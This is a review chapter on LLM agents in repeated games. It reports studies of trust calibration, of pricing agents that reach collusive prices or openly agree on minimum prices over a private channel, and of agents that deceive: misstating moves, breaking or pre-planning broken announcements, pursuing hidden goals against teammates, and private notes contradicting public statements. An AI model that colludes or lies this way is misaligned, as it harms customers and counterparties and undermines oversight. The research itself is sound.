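The timing of D's failures also affected whom Sonnet checked. When D failed in games 1 and 2, 57% of Sonnet's later checks were on D, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. Sonnet made about 2.1 checks per game in both cases.

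Refusing to trust is dangerous in this game. Suppose all four agents are alive and one more round of checking would make the password certain. Waiting carries a 25% chance of death if nobody else volunteers, so an agent that is more than 75% sure should volunteer now. In games where D sometimes failed, Flash made 5.6 checks per game, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds without a volunteer. Its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Trust was risky too, since wrong passwords caused 32% of GPT-5.1's deaths and only 1% of Flash's.

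Flash may also be a weaker player for reasons unrelated to trust, and the rules penalize delay heavily. Its caution might help in a task where mistakes are disastrous and waiting does little harm.

Models can check their partners too little as well as too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) shows this with 324 scenarios where the best decision can be calculated. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 cases where testing wasn't worth the price. But when it could learn about a partner only by giving up a small immediate saving, it did so in just one of 15 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios, so at least one current model can weigh these costs well.

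### Ordered and earned trust

Instructions can make an agent act as if it trusts another, but telling it to trust the other agent no matter what removes its reason to respond to how that agent behaves. The risk-seeking prompt had this effect on o3-mini, which sent $10 every time to a receiver that never returned anything. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 sent less when it got nothing back.

Earlier models did not reliably follow direct orders about trust. Xie and colleagues added either "you need to trust the other player" or "you must not trust the other player" to the prompt. Only a few models, including GPT-4, followed both orders, though most sent less money when told not to trust. Newer models probably follow such orders more consistently, which would make their payments even weaker evidence of what they expect from the other player.

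Earned trust depends on evidence, but that evidence usually reaches an agent as text in its prompt, which someone can forge. In *The Memory Curse*, the small model Gemma 3 12B cooperated in 51% of trust-game decisions when it could see the last two rounds, but in under 10% when it could see 80. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

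Agents may misjudge their partners even when they have an accurate record of past behavior. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) finds that models make poor use of past interactions when they judge their peers, and rely too much on superficial cues in the current conversation. Telling an agent exactly how reliable its partner is doesn't fully solve the problem. When Chu and Huang gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the correct probabilities, it fixed six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

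A more promising use of instructions is to prescribe how an agent learns whom to trust. A prompt in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) has the agent rate each partner from 0 to 1 after every episode, using facts from the history, then combine that rating with its previous trust score by a fixed formula. If the old score counts for 70% and the new rating for 30%, a partner with a score of 0.5 who earns a perfect rating rises to 0.65. The partner's conduct is meant to determine whether trust rises or falls, at a speed set by the prompt. But because the agent still makes the ratings, a charming partner could influence them.

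*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system in which an agent's trust score changes only after an outside process has judged whether its work was correct. For high-stakes decisions, the system uses a cautious estimate that allows for small samples, so five correct results out of five give a score of 0.57, while fifty out of fifty give 0.93. Trust earned in coding doesn't carry over to medicine, and an inactive agent's score moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days.

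Even this system can't start from evidence alone, because a new agent has a neutral score of 0.5 and no record. It can build a record only if another agent gives it work before it has proved reliable. The profit-maximizing o1-mini never took that first risk in ten rounds, so it learned nothing about its partner. An instruction to begin with a small test would have addressed the problem without telling the agent what to conclude.

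## How small changes of wording affect pricing agents

A shop that lets a language-model agent set its prices will probably ask it to maximise long-run profit. Like other payoff objectives in repeated games, this goal doesn't specify a strategy. The agent might undercut its rival, or keep its price high to encourage the rival to do the same. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested how much a few extra lines in the prompt affect that choice. Their August 2026 revision adds a test of a newer model.

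### The market and its benchmark prices

Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time in each of 300 periods. At prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm 1 sells

$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units. The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The 0.25 measures how different the products are, and a smaller number would make customers switch more readily for a lower price. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1 earns $(p_1 - 1)q_1$.

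Let *s* be the firm's share of the 100 potential sales. A small price rise earns more on each sale but loses some customers, and for a firm that cares only about its own profit in the current period, the two effects balance when

$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1-s}.$$

If both firms follow this rule, they charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would not lose a customer who switched from one product to the other, so it would replace $1-s$ with $1-2s$ and charge about 1.92.

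| | Price | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.47 | 47.1 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 36.5 | 33.7 |
| One firm undercuts the monopoly price | 1.66 against 1.92 | 62.2 against 21.7 | 41.2 against 20.1 |

The firms therefore face a social dilemma. Both do well at 1.92, but each could earn more for a while by cutting its price.

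Researchers usually place the average profit per firm, $\bar{\pi}$, on a scale between the two benchmarks:

$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{\bar{\pi} - 22.3}{33.7 - 22.3}.$$

The profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. A low score can also result from very high prices. If both firms charged 2.35, so many customers would leave that the index would be about 0.

### Two prompts with the same goal

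Each agent receives its production cost, a price above which nobody will buy, and the last 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits. It isn't given the demand formula or told that its rival is a language model, and it can't send messages. It keeps notes in two files, one for plans and one for insights, which the harness adds to its next prompt.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both make long-run profit the agent's top priority and ask it to explore many pricing strategies, but they end differently:

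- The **profit prompt** repeats the goal and concludes that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The **undercutting prompt** allows "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and includes a reminder that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. It also asks the agent to settle on a strategy only when it is confident that no other earns more.

Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars. The agents ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each prompt, and both firms in a market got the same prompt. They took their measurements from the last 50 periods.

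With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit 28.6, for an index of 0.55. The profit prompt led to higher prices (p < 0.00001), some above the monopoly price, and to higher profits (p < 0.05). GPT-4 priced well above the competitive level with either prompt, but the firms gained about half of what a monopolist could with the undercutting prompt and nearly all of it with the profit prompt.

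The difference in prices remained when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand. When they gave one firm a better product and ran each prompt 12 times, the evidence for a difference was only marginal (p < 0.10).

### Which words made the difference

The prompts differ in several ways at once, so this experiment can't show which phrase mattered. Fish and colleagues did rule out the explanation that only the undercutting prompt gave the agent useful information. They asked fresh agents whether a price below the competitor's typically sells more, and agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The reminder may still have worked by drawing attention to information the model already had.

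Their auction experiment changes much less of the text. Two bidders repeatedly compete for an item that both value equally. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, so full competition leaves no profit. Both prompts encourage risky exploration, and each adds a true statement. One adds that lower bids lead to lower payments and higher profits, and the other that higher bids are more likely to win. Over 12 runs with each prompt, the average profit was 11.5% of the item's value for bidders reminded of lower payments and 0.6% for bidders reminded of winning.

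Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in the same two-firm market, with and without a one-sentence reminder in the pricing prompt that "lowering your price may increase your sales volume". The table gives the collusion index for the three commercial models.

| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
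| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

These figures correct an error in the paper, which sets both profit benchmarks too low. The paper's index for Sonnet without the reminder is 1.04, which is too high because two firms can't earn more on average than a monopolist would. The correction lowers the scores but doesn't change the direction of any difference.

With only three to five runs per wording, chance could explain the gap for any one of these three models. But all nine models earned less with the reminder, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times if the models were independent and the sentence had no effect. In markets with three firms, seven of eight models earned less. These results are better evidence that a reminder about sales can lower profits than the original comparison was. The six small open-weight models had little collusion to reduce, since they earned roughly the competitive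 profit or less without the reminder.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reran both original prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs each. The gap between the prompts was just as clear (p = 0.00006), but prices were lower. About 76% of runs with the profit prompt ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% of runs with the undercutting prompt. GPT-4's high prices under both prompts therefore don't generalize to every model.

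Fish and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, but only with the profit prompt, so their results can't be used to measure the gap. Like GPT-4, GPT-5.2 set high prices. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.2, for an index of 0.43. Two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would have earned about 32.5 each, so the average must combine quite different prices. GPT-5.2 earned slightly less with the profit prompt than GPT-4 had with the undercutting prompt.

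### Replacing the agent's plans

GPT-4 also wrote different plans in its notes, with more about keeping prices unchanged when given the profit prompt and more about undercutting and exploring when given the undercutting prompt. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 60% came from agents with the profit prompt, and nearly all were about avoiding one.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation:

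1. They took a finished run and reset it to the start of one of periods 2 to 13.
2. They kept the price history but replaced one agent's plans with a worry about price wars, such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They also erased its insights.
3. They had the agent choose its price again and compared it with the price in the original run.

They did this with three sentences for both agents in 12 periods of each of the 42 runs, which gave 3,024 new prices. They then repeated the test with four sentences about undercutting. The table shows the average change in price.

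| New plan | All runs | Profit-prompt runs | Undercutting-prompt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Each kind of plan had a larger effect on agents whose prompt did not already favour it. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they did not mention them.

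The written plans influenced prices. Erasing the insights could have changed prices by itself, and the experiment had no condition that only erased them. But both tests erased the insights, so the erasure can't easily explain why the two kinds of plan moved prices in opposite directions. The difference between the two results, 0.077, is about a sixth of the gap between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

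It is less certain that worry about price wars caused the original gap. Only about one plan sentence in 370 mentioned a price war. The test also covered a single decision early in each run, while the main results come from the last 50 periods. An agent that reads "avoid drastic drops" in its own plans may raise its price to follow the plan, whatever it expects its rival to do.

### Rewards and punishments

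In the standard theory of collusion, firms keep prices high because each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. To look for this pattern, Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both firms' previous prices:

$$p_t = \text{constant} + \gamma \times \text{own last price} + \delta \times \text{rival's last price}.$$

Garra did the same with DeepSeek.

| Agents | γ (own last price) | δ (rival's last price) |
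|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting prompt | 0.829 | 0.165 |

A positive δ means agents tend to cut their prices after a rival does, and γ measures how long the reaction lasts. With GPT-4, both were larger for the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a steeper scheme of rewards and punishments.

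But a firm that isn't trying to punish its rival would also follow the rival's price down. In this market, a firm that always picks its most profitable price for the current period would cut its price by about 4 cents when its rival cuts by 10. GPT-4 reacted less than that. The estimates imply that if a rival makes a lasting cut of 10 cents, an agent with the profit prompt eventually lowers its price by δ/(1 − γ) times that amount, or about 2 cents, and one with the undercutting prompt by 0.3 cents.

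A reaction this weak shouldn't deter a rival from cutting its price. If the rival permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and the agent responded at this rate, the rival would still earn about 39 per period instead of 33.7. GPT-4 might react more strongly to a large cut than to the mostly small changes behind these estimates, but the regression doesn't show that it would.

The DeepSeek results also fit the punishment theory poorly. DeepSeek's agents at first reacted more strongly to a rival's price cut with the undercutting prompt, even though that prompt led to lower prices. With either prompt, they would eventually match almost all of a lasting cut, yet they kept prices lower than GPT-4 did.

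The theory also predicts that impatient agents collude less. Fish and colleagues tested this by changing the goal in the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner "is always preferred to profit received later". Over 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without the change. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the agents think about it more.

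A simpler explanation is that the new goal doesn't specify how impatient to be. If a price cut ended cooperation forever, cutting would pay only for an agent that valued next period's profit at less than about 39% of this period's:

$$\frac{41.2 - 33.7}{41.2 - 22.3} \approx 0.39.$$

An agent can prefer earlier profit without being nearly that impatient. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varies patience more directly by giving agents different time horizons for maximising profit. It finds that differences between agents weaken collusion.

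### With and without a private channel

Agents in these experiments could communicate only through their prices. In its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic put three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost in a pricing game where each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Agents in a vending-machine simulation that Fish and colleagues cite also used messages to collude.

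When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is much weaker than for the explicit agreements. Sellers with equal costs can also match prices when competition drives prices down to cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were. Copies of one model might also choose the same price because they respond alike to the same situation, as the same study found in other tasks. The explicit agreements show that a profit goal with no mention of collusion can lead agents to fix prices openly if they have a direct channel.

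### Markets with different models

Competing shops may well use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied markets of four firms using small models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 Nano. Every agent had the same short prompt to maximise long-run profit. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows eight of the combinations.

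| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Changing the model made as much difference here as rewording the prompt did in the other experiments. GPT's score was negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that the firms lost customers, not because the firms competed.

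The opening price seems to matter a great deal. Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50 in every run. Prices usually fell for about 30 periods and then stayed at whatever level they had reached. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, prices stayed at 3.00, which left each firm with less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative outcome.

The agents rarely punished rivals for undercutting these prices. After period 30, a Gemini firm newly undercut by a rival lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude firm 18%. High prices may therefore last because agents stop looking for a better price, even without the threat of a price war. If so, the undercutting prompt's invitation to explore risky options could matter as much as the reminder about sales.

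Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets with Gemini tended to be more collusive than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, and those with Claude but not Gemini tended to be less collusive. After Lee corrected for the number of tests, only one of the seven mixed markets, the one with all four models, still had a significant result, and only on one of two tests.

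The firm that kept prices up often did not profit most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but the DeepSeek firms had a profit index of 0.87 and the Gemini firms 0.59. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four models compete, except that Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

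### Regulating the instructions

Competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, and none of these prompts contains or suggests one. A regulator who read the profit prompt would find only ordinary business advice. Banning suspicious phrases wouldn't help, because part of the difference seems to come from a reminder missing from the profit prompt.

Regulators could instead require certain sentences in prompts. A reminder that lower prices increase sales volume appears to help, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had an index of 0.71 with it. Garra tried a warning that an antitrust regulator was watching the market and might impose penalties. With this warning, DeepSeek's average price under the profit prompt fell from 1.73 to 1.58, still above the competitive price of 1.47.

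Deducting a penalty from the firms' profits worked better, bringing the price down to 1.51. The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents did not know its formula and saw only that high prices earned less. The ranking of the two measures is tentative because each condition had seven runs. A real regulator would have trouble setting the penalty, because it depends on the competitive price. Garra could calculate that price from the demand formula, but nobody knows it exactly in a real market.

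Firms may not want to use wording that lowers prices. Fish and colleagues found that two firms earned more in total when both used the profit prompt than when both used the undercutting prompt. But when the two firms used different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival.

Reading the agents' reasoning would catch some collusion. Lee and Park found that the collusive Claude models openly described cooperative intentions and priced accordingly. Of the nine models, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what influenced its prices, yet it priced above the competitive level, so an auditor who checked only whether its reasoning was honest would have passed it. Lee and Park conclude that regulators should mainly examine the prices themselves.

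Sellers also can't rule out collusion by asking the model. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and the answer was no. A shop owner could believe that answer and still end up charging collusive prices. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that firms need to understand how their pricing technology works.

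Before using a pricing agent, a firm could test it against several simulated rivals, with a few harmless rewordings of the prompt. Large price differences between the versions would show that the wording partly determines the firm's pricing policy. The test would need to include rivals that use other models, since the same agent can settle at very different prices depending on its rivals.

Even with good evidence of high prices, it may be hard to decide which firm is responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, a rule against leading prices upwards would often have caught Gemini, which gained less than Claude or DeepSeek. A rule against the firm that gained most would usually have caught DeepSeek, which had only charged a few cents less than its rivals.

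## Deception that the objective does not ask for

An agent may lie because its instructions order it to, because they allow it, or because a lie helps it reach a goal that has nothing to do with honesty. The same false statement is evidence of something different in each case, so it matters which of four conditions an experiment used. The wordings here are invented:

| Condition | Example | What a lie is evidence of |
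|---|---|---|
| Ordered | "Mislead the other player about your next move." | The agent follows orders |
| Permitted | "You may lie." | The agent uses the freedom it has |
| Unmentioned | "Maximise your points." | The goal and the game were enough |
| Forbidden | "Maximise your points, but never lie." | The agent puts its goal above a rule |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used both extremes when they told some agents to mislead opponents through their code and others not to deceive.

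### Lying when it pays

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested models under instructions that did not mention deception and in a condition close to forbidding it. They note that earlier studies commonly instructed models to deceive. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They instructed eight models, none newer than 2024, to earn as many points for themselves as possible. In each trial, the model secretly chose A or B, then sent the other player a free-form message before that player chose. A trial counted as deceptive only if the message stated one move and the model had made the other, so vague messages did not count.

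The baseline game was matching pennies, where one player wins only if the other loses. Each version had 144 trials per model.

| Version | Misstated moves, all models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 19% | 0% and 49% |
| Stag hunt, where both can do well together | 15% | 0% and 42% |
| All payoffs are zero | 6% | 1% and 22% |
| Matching pennies, but the other player has already chosen | 4% | 0% and 17% |
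| Matching pennies with "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | 9% | 0% and 40% |

Models lied much less when a lie couldn't help them. The drop was significant for five of the eight models, both when the payoffs were zero and when the message came too late to matter. The stag hunt result is less clear, since only Claude Opus lied significantly less there. In 164 of the 172 stag hunt lies, the model announced the move with the high joint reward but had chosen the safe one, which looks more like caution than an attempt to harm the other player.

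Llama 3 70B's 49% rate of misstating its move may exaggerate how much it misled anyone. A player that chose at random and always announced A would also misstate its move half the time, and its messages would contain no information. But Llama's rate fell to 17% when the other player had already chosen, so its messages were not simply random.

The names of the moves also affected how often the models misstated them, even though the goal stayed the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, the models misstated 31% of their moves when the options were called "A" and "B", and 50% when they were called "cooperate" and "defect". Perhaps the word "cooperate" suggests a promise that "A" does not.

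The evidence that models with better reasoning ability lie more is weak. Taylor and Bergen measured how much more each model lied when lying could benefit it, then compared this with the model's score on a mathematics benchmark. Only one of three comparisons gave a significant correlation (0.81), and it covers just seven models. Without Claude Opus, the correlation falls to about 0.62 and is no longer significant. Asking models to reason step by step had no consistent effect, as Llama 3 70B lied more and two Claude models lied less.

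When the models played three games in a row with the same player, their overall rate of lying fell from 16% in the first game to 5% in the third. The researchers had expected more lies in the last game, because a player protecting its reputation has more reason to lie when doing so can't damage later games.

The moral reminder halved lying overall and eliminated it in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still lied in 40% of trials. A reminder is weaker than a ban, so these results don't show how often the models would break an explicit rule.

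### What the auction study counted

In *Do Language Models Deceive?*, several leading models bid against one another for works of art. Their instructions again did not mention deception, but they used it in 44% of competitive interactions. That figure is based on the models' own classification of their tactics, which included "false disinterest" and "strategic misdirection". The models' private reasoning also differed from their public statements.

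That standard is much broader than the one Taylor and Bergen used. A bidder who wants a painting but acts bored misleads the other bidders without making a false statement, and auction houses expect this. A model classifying its own behavior may also give an ordinary tactic a dramatic name or fail to label a real lie. The 44% is good evidence that the models described hiding their interest as a strategy, but it isn't comparable with a rate of misstated moves.

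### What permission adds

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, twenty GPT-5 mini agents build industry and armies while drawing on a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. Each turn, an agent declares whether it will attack next turn, and whom. The researchers compared these declarations with what the agents then did, and found that permission to lie raised the share of false declarations from 44% to 65%.

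| Type of lie | Declared | Did | Without permission | With permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Attack | Nothing | About 26% | About 30% |
| Diversion | Attack one agent | Attacked another | 17% | 34% |
| Backstab | No attack | Attacked | 2% or less | 2% or less |

The shares for bluffs follow from the other figures. Most of the increase came from diversion, and permission hardly affected backstabbing.

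The 44% includes cases where an agent changed its mind. If an agent declares an attack and then calls it off because its target has built an army, the study still counts a bluff. The rise to 65% is better evidence that wording has an effect, because permission gives an agent no new reason to change its plans. But some agents may have taken the permission to mean that declarations don't matter, and stopped trying to keep theirs.

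The 2% backstabbing rate also understates how often agents broke promises of peace. It is a share of all declarations, including threats, but an agent can backstab only after promising peace. The share of peace promises that agents broke would be a better measure of treachery.

More agents survived when they were allowed to lie, even though attacks also became more frequent. Survival rose from 26% to 40% when agents had no record of one another's honesty, and from 32% to 47% when they did. Having that record made backstabbing rarer but left the overall rate of lying about the same.

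### Sorting broken announcements by who gains

A bluff that spares its target and a broken promise of peace both count as lies, though their effects are opposite. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, separate such cases by comparing each broken announcement with what would have happened if the agent had kept it. Let $s$ be the list of everyone's announced actions, $s_{-i}$ the same list without agent *i*'s own, and $a_i$ what agent *i* really does. The change in the agent's payoff is

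$$\text{gain}_i = u_i(a_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s),$$

and they calculate the change in the group's welfare in the same way. Both calculations assume that everyone else does what they announced. A lie is *win-win* if the agent gains and the group doesn't lose, *selfish* if the agent gains and the group loses, *altruistic* if the group gains and the agent doesn't, and *sabotaging* if neither gains.

Examples of three of the types come from a fishing game in which three agents each catch up to five fish. If the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. In these examples, the other two agents have announced four fish each. The selfish example comes from another game, the Diner's Dilemma, because an agent that makes the lake collapse earns nothing. The paper still counts a few selfish lies in the fishing game. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally.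 A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. In the example, the other four have announced cheap dishes.

| Type | Announced | Did | Agent's payoff | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Catch 2 | Caught 1 | 0 → 1 | Lake survives instead of collapsing |
| Altruistic | Catch 2 | Caught 0 | 0 → 0 | Lake survives instead of collapsing |
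| Sabotaging | Catch 1 | Caught 2 | 1 → 0 | Lake collapses instead of surviving |
| Selfish | Cheap dish | Expensive dish | $3 → $6.80 | Bill rises from $10 to $16 |

The labels can be misleading. The agent labelled an altruist in this example loses nothing by breaking its word. In another game, an agent says it won't do a job that would lower its own payoff, then volunteers anyway. This counts as sabotage if another agent was already going to do the job.

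A win-win lie may also stop benefiting everyone if others lie too. Suppose the three agents each announce that they will catch two fish. Any one of them can catch five without harm if the other two keep their word, because the total is then nine. If all three catch five, the total is fifteen and they lose everything.

Shi and colleagues tested nine models in six games, each played once. The instructions gave each agent the goal of maximising its own payout and did not mention lying. The models failed to follow through on 56.6% of their announcements. They told a win-win lie in 73% of the cases where one was available, and a selfish lie in 38%. The researchers conclude that most models are more willing to pursue harmless gains than to profit at others' expense.

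Their detailed results suggest a less flattering explanation: most models followed their own payoff, and the game determined whether this hurt anyone else. In the Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game, where a selfish lie is the most profitable choice, models told one in about three quarters and two thirds of opportunities, respectively. GPT-5 did so at essentially every opportunity in both games. The 38% average is probably lower because it includes games like Weakest Link, in which the group's reward depends on the member who works least. Models can sometimes tell a selfish lie in that game, but a win-win lie always has a higher payoff.

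"Lie" is also too strong a word here, because the models didn't choose their announcements. The researchers presented each possible announcement to the model as its own, including some that no sensible agent would make. The 56.6% therefore measures how readily models break announcements assigned to them. According to a review by GPT-5.1, the reasoning behind half of the 20,428 broken announcements never mentioned the announcement. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign of unreflective optimisation more than deliberate deceit, though the prompt had asked only for brief reasoning.

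### Plans to break one's word

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixed this problem by letting agents write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. If the plan already differed from the announcement, the agent had not simply changed its mind.

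In groups of identical agents, models broke about 49% of their announcements, and in about 79% of those cases their plan already differed from what they announced. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where fewer than 5% of its broken announcements differed from its plan. It usually announced what it planned, then changed its action after hearing the other agents' announcements, which is a normal use of an announcement stage.

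The instructions may have suggested lying without mentioning it. The planning prompt asked what the agent would do and then, separately, what it would say. An agent could easily infer from this that the two answers may differ. The experiment is therefore good for detecting planned lies, but it doesn't reliably show how often agents would think of lying without such a hint.

No model was honest or dishonest across the board. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in Weakest Link and broke 62% in the volunteering game. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10% to 99%. The results for the Diner's Dilemma show how little the rate reveals about harm:

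| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken announcements | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Usual order | Expensive | Expensive | Cheap |
| Average payoff per round | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.99 |
| Average trust in the others (1–5) | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

GPT-5.2 announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones, which counts as selfish under the sorting scheme. Llama did the reverse, which counts as altruistic. The Llama agents earned nearly the highest equal payoff possible for five diners, yet they trusted one another least, because the trust scale measured whether agents kept their word.

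Claude changed more than the others in this game. It broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, but it kept ordering expensive dishes, so it became more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the public goods game, Claude became both more honest and more generous, and by the end it contributed about two tokens out of five. GPT-5.2 began to announce truthfully that it would contribute almost nothing.

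### Groups that read announcements differently

Next, the researchers put different models in the same group. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned $0.82 a round, while the GPT agents earned $2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned $0.02 and the Claude agents earned $2.62 each. Groups that mixed only Claude and GPT had no earnings gap. The researchers attribute the gap to Llama treating announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and don't bind the speaker.

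Llama did lose money, but its partners' false announcements may not be the reason. In groups made up only of its own copies, Llama ordered cheap dishes even though everyone had announced expensive ones, so it wasn't simply copying announcements. It may just have a habit of ordering cheaply, which selfish partners can exploit whatever anyone announces. Llama did adapt somewhat to selfish partners. If the other four always order expensive dishes, Llama gets $2 for doing the same and loses $1.80 for ordering a cheap one. On that assumption, its average earnings imply that it ordered cheaply in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude, compared with nearly all rounds among its own copies. Testing Llama with scripted partners that make fixed announcements would show how much its orders depend on what partners announce.

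The pattern also reverses in one case, when two Llama agents joined three GPT agents. The Llama agents averaged $4.38 and the GPT agents $1.53. This could be a labelling error. In the El Farol game, where agents decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, Llama broke 98% of its announcements when the group had one GPT agent. For groups with two GPT agents, the reported figures are 43% for Llama and 93% for GPT, as if someone had swapped the names.

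### A private goal inside a team

Lying to the other team is part of Werewolf, so a lie to a teammate reveals more about an agent's objective. *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game* gives some agents individual objectives that lead them to play benevolently, individualistically or malevolently, even at the expense of their own team.

These agents often achieved their private goals, especially in powerful roles. They remained coherent and adjusted their arguments and votes to suit the new goal. This is direct evidence that an individual objective can override the one that comes with a role. But an agent with a malevolent objective is told to work against others, so misleading its team is close to following instructions. The individualistic agents are a better test of unrequested deception, because their objective gives them a reason to mislead teammates without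 requiring it.

### One model against weaker opponents and against itself

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players need alliances to survive, but only one can win, so the winner eventually has to betray an ally. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played 162 games, with a public chat and an optional private channel for thinking.

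Gemini won 9% of the short games and 90% of the long ones. Its most elaborate trick was an "alliance bank", in which it offered to look after other players' chips, promised to return them and later declared the bank closed. In 16 games among four copies of Gemini, the bank never appeared, and the copies instead referred 377 times to a "rotation protocol" for taking turns fairly.

The rules and the goal of winning were the same, so the objective can't explain the difference. Gemini may exploit players it recognises as weak and cooperate with those it expects to reciprocate. It's also possible that four copies tend to make and accept the same proposals, and the first one happened to be a rotation. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, but this isn't evidence of fairness, because four equally skilled cheats would also win about a quarter each. A record of who broke the rotation, and when,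 would be more useful than a count of phrases.

Private notes contradicted public statements in 107 cases across the series. GPT-OSS never used the private channel in 146 games, so comparing notes with statements could not have detected any lies it told.

### Is a bluff misconduct?

Bluffing in poker isn't considered fraud, and many of these results can be defended in the same way. Taylor and Bergen told models to maximise their own points in a game where honesty could lose them points and no rule forbade lying. Another game, So Long Sucker, can't be won without betrayal. Taylor and Bergen decline to judge whether models should deceive, and they point out that deception isn't always a fault.

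The defence works if the other players know that statements may be false and have agreed to play on those terms. It is much weaker when an agent lies to a supplier, who has made no such agreement. Even when everyone gets the same rules, as in *When Agents Lie*, one model may rely on statements that another regards as meaningless.

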